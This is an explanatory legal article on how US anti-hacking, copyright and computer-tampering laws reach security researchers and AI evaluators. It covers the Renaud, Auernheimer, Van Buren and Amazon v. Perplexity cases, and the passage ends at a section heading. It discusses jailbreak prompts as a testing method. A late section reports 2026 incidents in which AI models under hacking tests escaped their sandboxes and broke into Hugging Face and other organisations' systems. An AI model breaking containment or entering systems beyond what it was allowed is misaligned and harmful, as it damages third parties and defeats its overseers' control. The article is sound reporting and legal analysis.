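# How hacking, copyright, wiretap and trade secret laws reach auditors and whistleblowers, and how AI safety laws can avoid it

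## Why laws against intruders also reach the people who check technology

Independent evaluation is the testing of a product or an AI model by people whom its developer neither employs nor directs, such as security researchers, academics and journalists. Whistleblowers are insiders, such as employees or contractors, who report wrongdoing or danger, and they can reveal what outsiders cannot see. In the United States, laws written to stop hackers, copyright pirates, eavesdroppers and thieves of business secrets often cover what both groups do. Since 2025 legislators have also begun to pass laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. How much of the older problem carries over to AI depends partly on the wording of these new laws.

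In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, was collecting public data on teachers' accreditation from a Missouri state website. To work out how to gather it, he opened the page's source code, the HTML text that every visitor's browser receives. The page had no password, and its source code contained a field labelled "Educator SSN" with a nine-digit number below it. According to KCUR's *Prosecutor found no ‘criminal intent’ by reporter accused of hacking* (2022), he confirmed with teachers he knew, and with a cybersecurity professor, Shaji Khan, that these were social security numbers. He then told the state and promised to hold his story until it had fixed the fault. Officials at the education department first wanted to thank him, and an FBI agent told them that the incident "is not an actual network intrusion".

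Governor Mike Parson called Renaud a hacker. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Missouri governor labels reporter a hacker, threatens criminal prosecution* (2021) records that Parson announced an investigation the day after the story ran and said the state would pursue a prosecution and a civil suit. Four months later, the county prosecutor, Locke Thompson, declined to bring charges. He told reporters he had found no criminal intent, though what Renaud did "may have technically been a crime".

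### One act, two purposes

Renaud read the source code, recognised the numbers and checked that they were real, as an identity thief would have done. He then wrote to the website's owner instead of using or selling the numbers.

Much technical checking uses methods that intruders also use. For *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) drafted a description of ordinary security testing to send to manufacturers. It listed fuzz testing (feeding a program malformed input until something breaks) and reverse engineering (working out how finished software functions), both of which criminals use to look for a way in. Some research also involves pretence. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao and Sellars, 2025) classifies the security research methods that a court could regard as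 deceptive. A common example is inventing a user account to see which advertisements a platform shows to different kinds of people.

AI testing fits this pattern closely. An evaluator who is red-teaming a model (trying to make it misbehave to find its weaknesses) may type the same jailbreak prompt as someone who wants the forbidden answer. Shayne Longpre and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2024, observed that AI companies aimed their terms of service at malicious users, but the same terms also restricted safety researchers. Evaluators can't avoid the problem by following the rules, because a test that leaves out everything an attacker would try gives little information about attackers.

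Researchers differ from intruders in what they do afterward, and the difference works against them. The disclose.io post *Above the Parapets* (2026) quotes one person as saying, "Researchers publish their results; bad actors don't." Publication gives anyone who wants to complain a name and an account of the method.

### Five parts of a statute

Five parts of any such law determine whom it covers. Missouri's law is an example of how they fit together. In the table, the criminal provision comes from WomensLaw's *Tampering with computer data* and the civil provision from Justia's *Tampering with computer data, computer equipment, or computer users* (2005).

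| Part | What it settles | Missouri's version |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act | Which conduct can break the law at all | Includes accessing a computer and intentionally examining information about another person; taking or disclosing data; receiving data known to come from a violation |
| Permission | Whose consent makes the act lawful | "Authorization"; the section does not state who gives it or how |
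| State of mind | What the person must have known or intended | Acting knowingly, and without authorisation or reasonable grounds to believe in it |
| Who may bring a case | The state alone, or private parties too | Prosecutors; also the owner or lessee of the system or data |
| Penalties | What the accused stands to lose | Up to a year in jail and a $2,000 fine, more for fraud; in a civil suit, damages and possibly the other side's legal fees |

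Thompson complained that the offence "basically describes someone using a computer to look up someone's information". That is a fair description of the first row of the table. The prohibited act is so ordinary that whether it is a crime depends almost entirely on permission, which the two sides disputed. The governor's spokeswoman said that the information "was not freely available" and that nobody had authorised Renaud. His defenders answered that the state had sent the numbers to every visitor's browser. The section's wording does not settle the dispute. The person whose permission counts is also often the person whom the finding will embarrass.

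The requirement in the state-of-mind row protects people less than it seems to, because someone who is aware of what they are doing acts "knowingly" even if their motive is good. The clause on receiving data could arguably have covered Khan and the newspaper too, and Parson promised to hold accountable "all those who aided this individual". An owner who wins a civil suit can recover the reasonable cost of verifying that the access altered or damaged nothing. The court may also award the owner legal fees, but the section provides no award for a defendant who wins.

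### Prosecutions, lawsuits and letters

In a criminal case, a government accuses someone of a crime, and a conviction can bring a fine, prison and a criminal record. A civil case usually begins when a private party sues. It cannot lead to prison or a criminal record, but the court can order the loser to pay or issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. A party that defies an injunction faces further sanctions. Park and Albert (2024) point out in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* that civil liability covers a wider range of conduct, since breaking a contract, for instance, is a civil wrong but not a crime. They identify eight areas of US law that can create risk for a security researcher, one of which is the federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

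Prosecutors have broad discretion and can choose not to charge conduct they believe is an offence. Companies have no duty to show similar restraint, though most do not sue. Park and Albert attribute this to cost, inconvenience and reputation, and add that firms with experienced security teams know that threats discourage other people from reporting flaws. Large organisations without that experience are more likely to answer a report with a demand letter, also called a cease-and-desist letter, in which the company or its lawyer threatens legal action unless the recipient stops or retracts. A company can send one cheaply and without a judge's review. In rare cases, a company may sue to deter others even though it expects to lose.

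It therefore matters how a statute protects good-faith research, meaning testing done to find and fix faults in a way designed to avoid harm. The statute can exclude such research from the offence, so that the accuser must show that the conduct falls within the prohibition. Or it can provide an affirmative defence, which the accused must raise and usually prove after being charged or sued.

If Missouri's offence had excluded reading whatever a public website sends to every visitor, the state would have had to show that Renaud did something more than that, and its threat would have looked weak from the start. If the law had instead made it a defence to examine data in order to report a flaw, Renaud would probably have had a good defence, but he could have used it only after being charged. He would also have needed a lawyer, records of each step he took and a court willing to believe his account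 of his motives. A defence is therefore much less useful against a threatening letter than in court, because the recipient has to consider what it would cost to get far enough to use it.

### Measuring the chilling effect

A chilling effect occurs when people abandon lawful and useful activity for fear of legal or other penalties. Measuring it means counting things that did not happen. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues note that a researcher may drop a project for several reasons at once and be unable to separate them herself. Investigators therefore mostly use questionnaires or interviews to ask people what they feared and what they did about it.

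The Gamero-Garrido survey is the most careful of the questionnaires. Its designers wanted figures because an industry group, the Business Software Alliance, had argued in a copyright rulemaking that there was "very little in the record" to show researchers holding back. They wrote to 1,369 people from public mailing lists on software vulnerabilities and got 110 usable responses. To avoid leading respondents, they listed legal concerns alongside four other possible reasons for not studying a product, such as lack of time or computing power. Just over 38 per cent agreed that legal concerns had stopped them studying a product, but 40 of the 110 strongly disagreed. Strong agreement was about one and a half times as common for legal concerns as for the other reasons on average. About half had at some point feared legal action, 22 per cent had been threatened with it, and two people had been defendants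 in court.

The same team also tested whether asking permission first would solve the problem. Two academics and two independent researchers wrote to 75 companies asking for consent to examine a product. In the 53 cases the team could compare, the academics got consent from 13 of 33 companies and the independent researchers from 2 of 20. Most consents came with conditions, and four companies wanted editorial control over the published findings.

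A larger and earlier survey measured hesitation over reporting. In 2015 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) convened companies and researchers to discuss how people disclose software flaws, and one of the resulting groups, the Awareness and Adoption Group, surveyed 414 researchers. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports that 60 per cent cited the threat of legal action. That doesn't mean 60 per cent stayed silent, because the question asked for any "reasons for hesitation" that occurred to people when considering a report. In the same survey 92 per cent said they generally practised some form of coordinated disclosure, telling the responsible company and allowing time for a fix before publishing, and only 4 per cent typically revealed nothing. The group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it might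 push researchers away from their usual choices.

*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports the newest figures, from a pilot survey of 112 security researchers and journalists. Half had received at least one legal threat. Among people reporting threats against themselves or their employers, about 8 per cent reported a lawsuit. Of those who received legal threats, 63 per cent did not retract or change their work. Fear of threats had affected the work of 44 per cent of the whole sample, but that figure covers threats from criminals as well as legal threats.

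Interviews don't give reliable percentages, but they explain more. *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research* (Schneier, 2018) reported on interviews that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, published that year with 20 researchers, half of them academics. The interviews covered what the researchers weigh when starting a project and whether threats had chilled their own or colleagues' work. Nearly half of the researchers named the copyright law on digital locks as a significant risk. According to Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is*, most who raised it could tell when a project touched that law, but few could tell what it allowed them to do. Some avoided any product that came with a licence agreement, while others thought such agreements unenforceable and carried on. Trouble tended to come at disclosure, when the company learns that someone has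 been examining its product.

*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) draws on accounts from 36 researchers in the United States and Britain, who described 130 projects and incidents, and from eight professionals who support researchers in legal difficulty. Participants described abandoning projects and withholding findings. Some kept lists of flaws they were afraid to disclose, which leaves the flaws unfixed and makes the researcher a target. One said a stranger had offered a large sum for the list and for the researcher's silence. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), a summary of the study, reports that participants named contract law far more often than any other source of risk, including the anti-hacking statutes that get most of the attention.

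### What court records miss and what surveys inflate

Court judgments show very little of this problem. Renaud's case does not appear among them because nobody filed it. In the 2017 survey, about 24 people had received threats, but only two had been defendants. Several of the others had taken down files or dropped the name of a product. One lawyer told Park and Thomas that appearing on a client's behalf is often enough to make a company go away. That is a good outcome for the client, but it leaves no public record and does not clarify the law, which Park and Albert say is ambiguous partly because so few cases have been decided.

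Surveys probably err in the other direction, because people who have received a legal threat are more likely to answer a questionnaire about legal threats. Doe and Whittaker expected this of their volunteers, the NTIA group admitted to selection bias, and the 2017 survey's 110 usable responses amount to 8 per cent of the people invited. Park and Thomas chose researchers because they had experience of legal risk, so their study cannot show how common it is. Respondents also used "threat" loosely, and in the 2017 answers it ranged from emails with veiled hints to talk of arrest. Their answers were not always consistent, as a quarter of those who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had kept them from a target. Some fear rests on mistakes about the law, which came up in the 2018 interviews, according to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with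 risks stemming from their activities*. By definition, a chilling effect deters lawful and useful work, but no survey checked whether the abandoned projects were lawful and useful, and the law may have been right to discourage a few of them.

The evidence allows some confidence that legal worry changes what a substantial minority of researchers study or report, and that threats greatly outnumber lawsuits, but it isn't enough to estimate how many flaws went unfound. The older numbers may also overstate the problem today, since Xiao and Sellars judge that the long-discussed risks have become better understood and "in some respects considerably improved". Researchers in the 2026 interviews doubted that the gains would last, because many rest on informal decisions or non-binding guidance.

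### The case for writing broadly

Legislators have real reasons to write broad prohibitions. An intruder caught before any sale or extortion can say that he was testing the system and meant to report what he found. Prosecutors can use logs to prove access, but they have to infer its purpose. If they had to prove a bad motive in every case, a thief who had drafted a vulnerability report as cover would be hard to convict. Even Longpre and colleagues, who want protection for AI researchers, say the hard part of protecting researchers' accounts is telling legitimate research from malicious use. Broad wording also stays useful longer than a list of banned techniques, because attackers invent new ones.

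Checking a system for flaws can also put bystanders at risk. Parson complained, in Raw Story's *Claim that reporter hacked Missouri state website was debunked*, that Renaud could have reported the fault "without taking anybody's personal information". Renaud replied that he needed to know whether the numbers were real. But the teachers had not agreed to have their data used for this, and a less scrupulous finder might have downloaded all 100,000 records to make the same point. Companies worry about this too. One that gave Gamero-Garrido's team permission asked them to "only ever target your own accounts and products". Disclosing a flaw before it is fixed also endangers users, and more than a quarter of the NTIA group's respondents had at some time gone public after a company missed their deadline.

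These are strong arguments for limiting how people test, but weaker arguments for leaving the limits to discretion, as a broad statute does in practice. Discretion worked for Renaud in the end, but Thompson did not declare the conduct lawful. He cited the absence of intent and the cost to taxpayers. Another prosecutor could have weighed those differently, and a private plaintiff need not weigh them at all. Thompson also suggested that lawmakers might revise the section. The section's text on WomensLaw, updated in December 2025, still makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation and intentionally examine information about another person.

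## Anti-hacking law: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The federal counterpart of Missouri's law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It expanded a 1984 statute that covered only government computers and those holding national security or financial data. In 1996 Congress extended the CFAA to any "protected computer", a term that now covers any machine used in or affecting interstate commerce. That means almost everything connected to the internet, including the servers that run commercial AI models.

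### What the text covers

Much of the statute deals with extortion, fraud, trafficking in passwords and deliberate damage, but researchers worry about paragraph (a)(2) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18 § 1030*. It covers anyone who obtains information from a protected computer by intentionally entering it "without authorization" or by an act that "exceeds authorized access". The prosecutor does not have to show that the accused damaged, sold or misused anything.

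Congress never defined "without authorization", but it defined "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". The definition doesn't specify whether entitlement depends on how the owner has configured the machine or on a contract or workplace rule, and much of the litigation has been about that question.

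A first offence under (a)(2) carries up to a year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private gain, if the information was worth more than $5,000, or if the access furthered another crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass). A repeat offence carries up to ten years. Attempts and conspiracies are offences too.

Anyone who suffers "damage or loss" from a violation can also sue for compensation and an injunction. The plaintiff must usually show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Loss includes the cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage. A company that receives a vulnerability report will normally spend money on both, so a responsible report can help create the loss that makes a lawsuit possible. Park and Albert note that methods of counting these costs vary wildly. Since 2021 some courts have limited loss to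 technical harm, as a California judge did in X Corp.'s suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had studied hate speech on X.

Among investigators, the statute exempts only law enforcement and intelligence agencies. It has no exception for research or journalism, and no affirmative defence for good intentions. A researcher's protection therefore has to come from the meaning of those two phrases about authorisation.

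### A cancelled talk, a reversed conviction and a night in jail

In August 2008, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were due to speak at DEF CON, a hacker conference, about weaknesses in the fare cards of Boston's transit agency, the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA). Two days before the talk, the agency sued them and the university in *MBTA v. Anderson*. Its lawyers relied on paragraph (a)(5)(A), which covers anyone who knowingly "causes the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer. They argued that explaining the flaws to an audience was such a transmission. At an emergency hearing, a judge ordered the students not to provide information that would materially help anyone attack the fare system, and they cancelled the talk.

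Ten days later a different judge refused to extend the order, concluding that the provision probably covered sending code to computers, not speaking to people. By then the conference had ended without the talk. The order had also kept little secret, because attendees already had the slides and the MBTA had put the students' confidential report in the public court file.

*United States v. Auernheimer* raised the harder question of whether access to a website can be unauthorised when the site requires no password. In 2010 an AT&T web server returned a customer's email address whenever it received a request containing the identification number of that customer's iPad SIM card. Daniel Spitler wrote a program that guessed the numbers and collected about 114,000 addresses. His associate Andrew Auernheimer gave them to the news site Gawker, which reported the flaw. Federal prosecutors in New Jersey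 treated the access as unauthorised. They charged what would ordinarily have been a misdemeanour as a felony, arguing that it furthered a violation of New Jersey's own computer law. A jury convicted Auernheimer in 2012, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

In 2014 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the conviction because the trial had been held in New Jersey, where neither the two men nor AT&T's servers had been. The judges did not decide whether the access was lawful, but noted in a footnote that they had seen no evidence of anyone getting past a password or a barrier in the code. Auernheimer had already spent about a year in prison. His case is a poor example of good-faith research, since he did not go to AT&T himself and prosecutors had chat messages about profiting from the data. But the theory of unauthorised access did not depend on those facts, and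 would have applied equally to an academic who ran the same program on fifty numbers and then telephoned the company.

Written permission does not always prevent an arrest. In 2019 Iowa's state court administration hired Coalfire, a security company, to test its security, including that of its buildings. Two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse at night, set off the alarm, and showed a letter of authorisation to the deputies who responded. The sheriff arrested them anyway, saying that the county owned the building and the state had no right to let anyone break in. Prosecutors charged them with burglary, not a CFAA offence, reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped it in January 2020. The men sued, and in January 2026 the county reportedly agreed to pay them $600,000.

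The same confusion can arise with computers. Park and Albert advise researchers to check that the person giving permission owns the device, and add that courts have not clarified who has to consent. An evaluator could face a similar problem when an AI developer rents its servers from a cloud company, at least if the test reaches beyond the model into the cloud company's systems.

### How the courts narrowed it

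For years, appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking a written rule could make access criminal. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the West, ruled in *United States v. Nosal* in 2012 that it could not, but other appeals courts ruled that it could.

The disagreement mattered to Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, computer scientists at Northeastern University who wanted to test whether hiring websites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. They planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers, but the sites' terms of service prohibited fake accounts, so on the broad reading the research was a federal crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, they asked a court in Washington, D.C. to declare that prosecuting them would violate their freedom of speech. Judge John Bates ruled in March 2020 that breaking a consumer website's terms was not, by itself, a CFAA offence. He reasoned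 that such terms were a bad basis for criminal liability because few people read them and companies can change them at will. Since the planned research was therefore not a crime, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding the free speech question. His was a trial court ruling, so it did not bind other judges.

The Supreme Court took up the issue in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. His department's rules forbade personal use of the database. The justices held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to access the database and his motive did not matter. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a person breaks this part of the law by obtaining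 information from off-limits areas of a computer, such as restricted files or databases, but not by using permitted information for an improper purpose. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry, meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a given part of it.

That much now binds every American court. But in a footnote the justices left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close a gate, or whether a contract or policy can too. A company may be able to make testing a crime by writing "no testing" into its terms if contracts count, but not if only technical barriers do. Park and Albert think that contract terms alone are unlikely to make access unauthorised, though some courts have found that terms combined with a cease-and-desist letter can.

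For websites that anyone can view without an account, the leading case is *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. hiQ, a data company, used automated tools to copy public LinkedIn profiles, a practice known as scraping, and LinkedIn sent it a letter demanding that it stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit reasoned that such pages require no authorisation, so LinkedIn had none to withdraw. The ruling is a little weaker than people often suppose. It came in an appeal over a preliminary injunction, where hiQ had only to raise serious questions, and LinkedIn later won a claim for breach of contract. Missouri is also in a different circuit, so the decision would have helped Renaud's lawyers but would not have bound a judge there.

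Data also isn't necessarily "public" just because it is accessible. Park and Albert cite decisions after *Van Buren* in which judges allowed CFAA claims or charges over a Google Drive document that anyone with its long, random-looking address could open, and over a misconfigured server that responded to commands from strangers. They suggest a rule of thumb that the CFAA is less likely to apply the easier a server is to find and reach without special tools or knowledge. By that standard, Renaud would be fairly safe, but Spitler's program, which guessed thousands of identification numbers, would still be a close case.

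### The 2022 charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told its lawyers not to prosecute good-faith security research under the CFAA. It defined such research, in terms borrowed from copyright rules, as access solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, carried out in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to promote security or safety. It added that claiming to do research would not protect people acting in bad faith, such as someone who finds a flaw to extort the owner. The department also said that merely breaking terms of service would not justify charges, and gave the example of creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which was almost exactly what Mislove and Wilson had planned to do.

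The policy also has a less noticed protection, set out in the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors. The government needs evidence that the accused knew, when they acted, the facts that put the access outside their permission. This would help someone who entered an unsecured system without realising that access was meant to be restricted. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) was still quoting the passage in October 2026.

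The policy is useful guidance for federal prosecutors, but it is an internal instruction, not law. A judge does not have to dismiss a case that conflicts with it, and a new Attorney General could withdraw it without asking Congress. It does not bind state prosecutors such as Thompson, and most states have their own computer crime statutes. It also does not prevent civil suits, which any injured company can bring. The terms "solely" and "primarily" are open to argument too, since a researcher may want a publication, a bounty or a consulting contract as well as a safer product.

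The definition also poses a problem for AI evaluation, much of which is not about security. Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, point out that evaluators also look for discrimination, toxic output, inaccuracy and synthetic intimate images, and that existing protections may not cover this work. By their account, the policy probably covers a tester who shows that a model leaks passwords, but may not cover one who shows that it ranks job applicants by race. The department had said it was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws.

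Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally. It does not change what counts as illegal access or withdraw the 2022 policy, but its enforcement section has no exception for research. Outside testers increasingly use AI tools, and one who misjudges the limits of their permission could fall within the priority.

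### Testing a hosted model

Most outside evaluators test a frontier model by sending prompts to a service that runs on the developer's computers, without accessing the model's files. How the CFAA applies depends on what they do on those computers.

An evaluator who prompts a model through their own account uses a login that the company issued, so their access is permitted. The company's terms may forbid adversarial testing, but under *Van Buren* a forbidden purpose does not make permitted access unauthorised, and *Sandvig* supports the same conclusion for terms of service. A company would have to persuade a court that its contract can itself bar access, a question the Supreme Court left open. This is the safest of the common methods under this statute, though the company can still close the account or sue for breach of contract.

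A jailbreak prompt is harder to fit into the statute than its name suggests. The user is still sending text through an interface that is open to them. The refusal comes from the model's training or from a filter the developer added, and the model generates the forbidden answer on request rather than retrieving it from a restricted file. A company could reply that its safeguards are a code-based barrier and that the user is not "entitled" to what lies behind them. That argument has some basis in the statutory definition, but it would make criminal liability depend on which answers a company had chosen to block, and courts have been moving away from letting website owners define crimes. A company might also try paragraph (a)(5)(A) and call the prompt a "command" that causes damage. It would then have to show that the tester intentionally impaired the integrity or availability of a system or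 its data, which would be hard to show from an odd answer in the tester's own chat window.

The risk is greater when a prompt makes the model disclose something the developer stored and meant to withhold, or run commands on a server outside the tester's own session, because the prompt then looks much more like a way through a closed gate. Geiger and Chopra warn that some AI research techniques may still create CFAA liability. An evaluator can reasonably regard an ordinary jailbreak as low risk, but the law is not settled, and no appellate court appears to have ruled on jailbreak prompts.

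Returning after a ban is legally riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit considered a company that let people manage several social networks from one page. Facebook users had let Power Ventures use their accounts, but the court held that the company's continued access after Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter was without authorisation. That is the law in the circuit where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. The 2022 charging policy gives little protection here, because it treats authorisation as ended once a person has received and understood a clear written revocation.

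An automated suspension may not have the same effect as a lawyer's letter. Park and Albert say that a technical block may or may not revoke access, and they cite a 2022 decision in which the plaintiffs had no plausible claim because they had done nothing to put the defendant on notice or deny it access. If a company lets anyone use a chatbot without logging in, a banned evaluator could also cite *hiQ* to argue that there was no permission to revoke. Opening a new account under a false name would weaken the evaluator's case. The guide advises anyone who has received a letter to stop and consult a lawyer if possible.

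*Van Buren* does not protect an evaluator who finds a way to read another customer's conversations, because the evaluator has entered a part of the system that their own login does not open. The lack of a password on the faulty page may not protect them either, as the Google Drive case shows. The charging policy was written for this situation, and a researcher who stops at the first record and reports the flaw has a good claim to its protection from federal prosecutors. The company could still sue if it can show $5,000 of loss. The usual way to reduce the risk is to open two accounts, put invented data in one and try to reach it from the other, which demonstrates the flaw without exposing a stranger's data.

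### When an AI agent does the browsing

All of this assumes that a person is accessing the computer directly. AI agents carry out a series of actions on a user's behalf, which raises the further question of who is accessing the computer. A federal appeals court first ruled on that question in August 2026.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent that can shop for the user. The agent sends screenshots of the page from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent out of its store, and Perplexity had chosen not to have the agent identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, relying on *Power Ventures*,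 found "strong evidence" of a CFAA violation and ordered Perplexity to stop. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) drew the worrying inference that breaking a website's terms might now support a CFAA claim.

The Ninth Circuit vacated her order. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and that the agent is a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so on these facts the shopper accessed Amazon with the agent's help. The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused, and worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for aiding Perplexity.

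Observers had disagreed about the case. Before the appeal ruling, the International Center for Law & Economics' *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap* predicted that Amazon would probably win and probably should, given the letter and the evasion of Amazon's blocks, but doubted that the CFAA was the right law for the dispute. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had called the trial judge's decision "a shockingly poor effort". Amazon asked the court to reconsider, complaining that the ruling "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" on which agents enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

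Amazon's complaint is partly reasonable, since a site owner may have good security reasons to want agents to identify themselves. But the decision limits owners less than Amazon suggests. Smith wrote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, and left open what would happen if a developer exercised more control over its agent. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the court also did not address authorisation or the $5,000 loss requirement. The trial judge had counted the hours Amazon's staff spent building tools to detect and block the agent as part of the loss. If other courts accept that method, a company could reach the threshold just by trying to keep an auditor out.

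Under the ruling's reasoning, a researcher who sends a commercial agent through a hiring site to look for discrimination is the person accessing the site, because the researcher gives the instructions. The maker of the agent is probably not liable. The researcher is in the same legal position as if they had clicked through the pages by hand. *Van Buren* still protects them, but they still risk liability if the site has told them to leave.

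### Agents that break out of tests

The other agent problem of 2026 is testers losing control of the models they test. In July OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking ability with some safeguards removed. The models were in a sandbox, a closed test environment whose one link to the outside was through third-party software. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how the models found a flaw in that software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, taking roughly 17,000 actions in under two days. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests that a "misconfiguration" had left connected to the internet.

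If an employee had done this by hand, the CFAA would obviously apply. Johnson reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would turn them into something like an indictment with a confession. But (a)(2) requires intentional access, and nobody at either company appears to have intended it. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official who helped develop its approach to good-faith research, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the present statute. Kiran Raj, another former official, expected that attributing an agent's intentions to the company would be hard (Tucker 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

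Cohen and colleagues argue that recklessness might be enough. They cite paragraph (a)(5)(B), which covers a person who accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage", and the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university and government networks and did more harm than he expected. Neither fits very well. Paragraph (a)(5)(B) requires recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. Morris meant his program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had tried to keep its models contained. Cohen and colleagues also suggest that victims could sue on the grounds that the harm was foreseeable, but the CFAA's civil section bars suits for the negligent design of software. Above the Law makes the practical objection that removing guardrails is the standard way to measure what a model can do.

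The argument from ignorance will get weaker with each incident, though. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, thinks that after several escapes a company can no longer say it did not know its models could escape. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and says Congress may need to act. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators", according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026).

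No court has yet decided whether a tester is liable under the CFAA when a model escapes. The answer matters to independent evaluators as well as large companies, because evaluators who measure a model's hacking ability have to run the same kind of experiment, usually with less money for containment and lawyers. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to lower a safeguard, who approved it and what containment they relied on. Evaluators would be wise to keep the same records, since they would need them to answer a charge of recklessness.

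## Anti-circumvention law: Section 1201 and the refused exemption for AI research

A researcher who buys a used voting machine and tests it at home faces little risk under the CFAA, because the owner of a computer can authorise access to it. But Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 can still make the work unlawful. It prohibits circumvention, which means bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was mainly worried about pirated films and music, but computer programs are copyrighted works too, and manufacturers lock the software in cars, tractors and pacemakers.

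### Two bans and their exceptions

Section 1201 bans circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work, and it also bans a class of tools. A measure counts if, in its ordinary operation, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment" to reach the work, as a password prompt does. Circumventing means decrypting, avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure without the copyright owner's authority. The 2024 request for an AI exemption depended largely on these two definitions.

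The other ban applies to anyone who makes, sells or offers the public a tool or service designed mainly for circumvention. It also covers tools that have little other commercial use, or whose makers market them for that purpose. Researchers worry about this ban because they often prove that a lock is weak by writing a program that opens it.

Neither ban requires anyone to have infringed a copyright. A person can break the law by bypassing a digital lock on software they own, even for a purpose that copyright law allows. Appeals courts disagree about whether the circumvention must still be connected to infringement. The Federal Circuit required a reasonable relationship between the two in a 2004 dispute over garage door remotes. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes the main American AI developers, rejected that requirement in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010).

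Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A court can order the defendant to stop and award either actual losses or a fixed sum of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. Criminal liability is narrower because prosecutors must show that the accused acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A first offence carries up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine. An academic who earns nothing from a project is therefore much more likely to be threatened with a lawsuit than prosecuted.

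The statute has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, but both have many conditions. Encryption researchers must have obtained the work lawfully, tried in good faith to get permission first, and broken no other law. A court also considers their training, how they published their findings, and whether they notified the copyright owner. Security testers need permission from the computer's owner or operator, and a court considers whether they used the results solely to improve that owner's security or shared them directly with the developer. Neither exception suits an outsider who wants to warn the public. In 2017 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended that Congress consider widening both exceptions.

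For other lawful uses, Congress created a rulemaking that lets the Librarian of Congress exempt particular classes of works every three years. The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office and must consult NTIA. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is hindering lawful uses of those works, or probably will within the next three years. An exemption lasts three years and covers only the act of circumvention. The Librarian has no authority to exempt circumvention tools, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to prohibition on circumvention of copyright protection systems for access control* (2021).

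### A withdrawn paper, an arrest and a constitutional challenge

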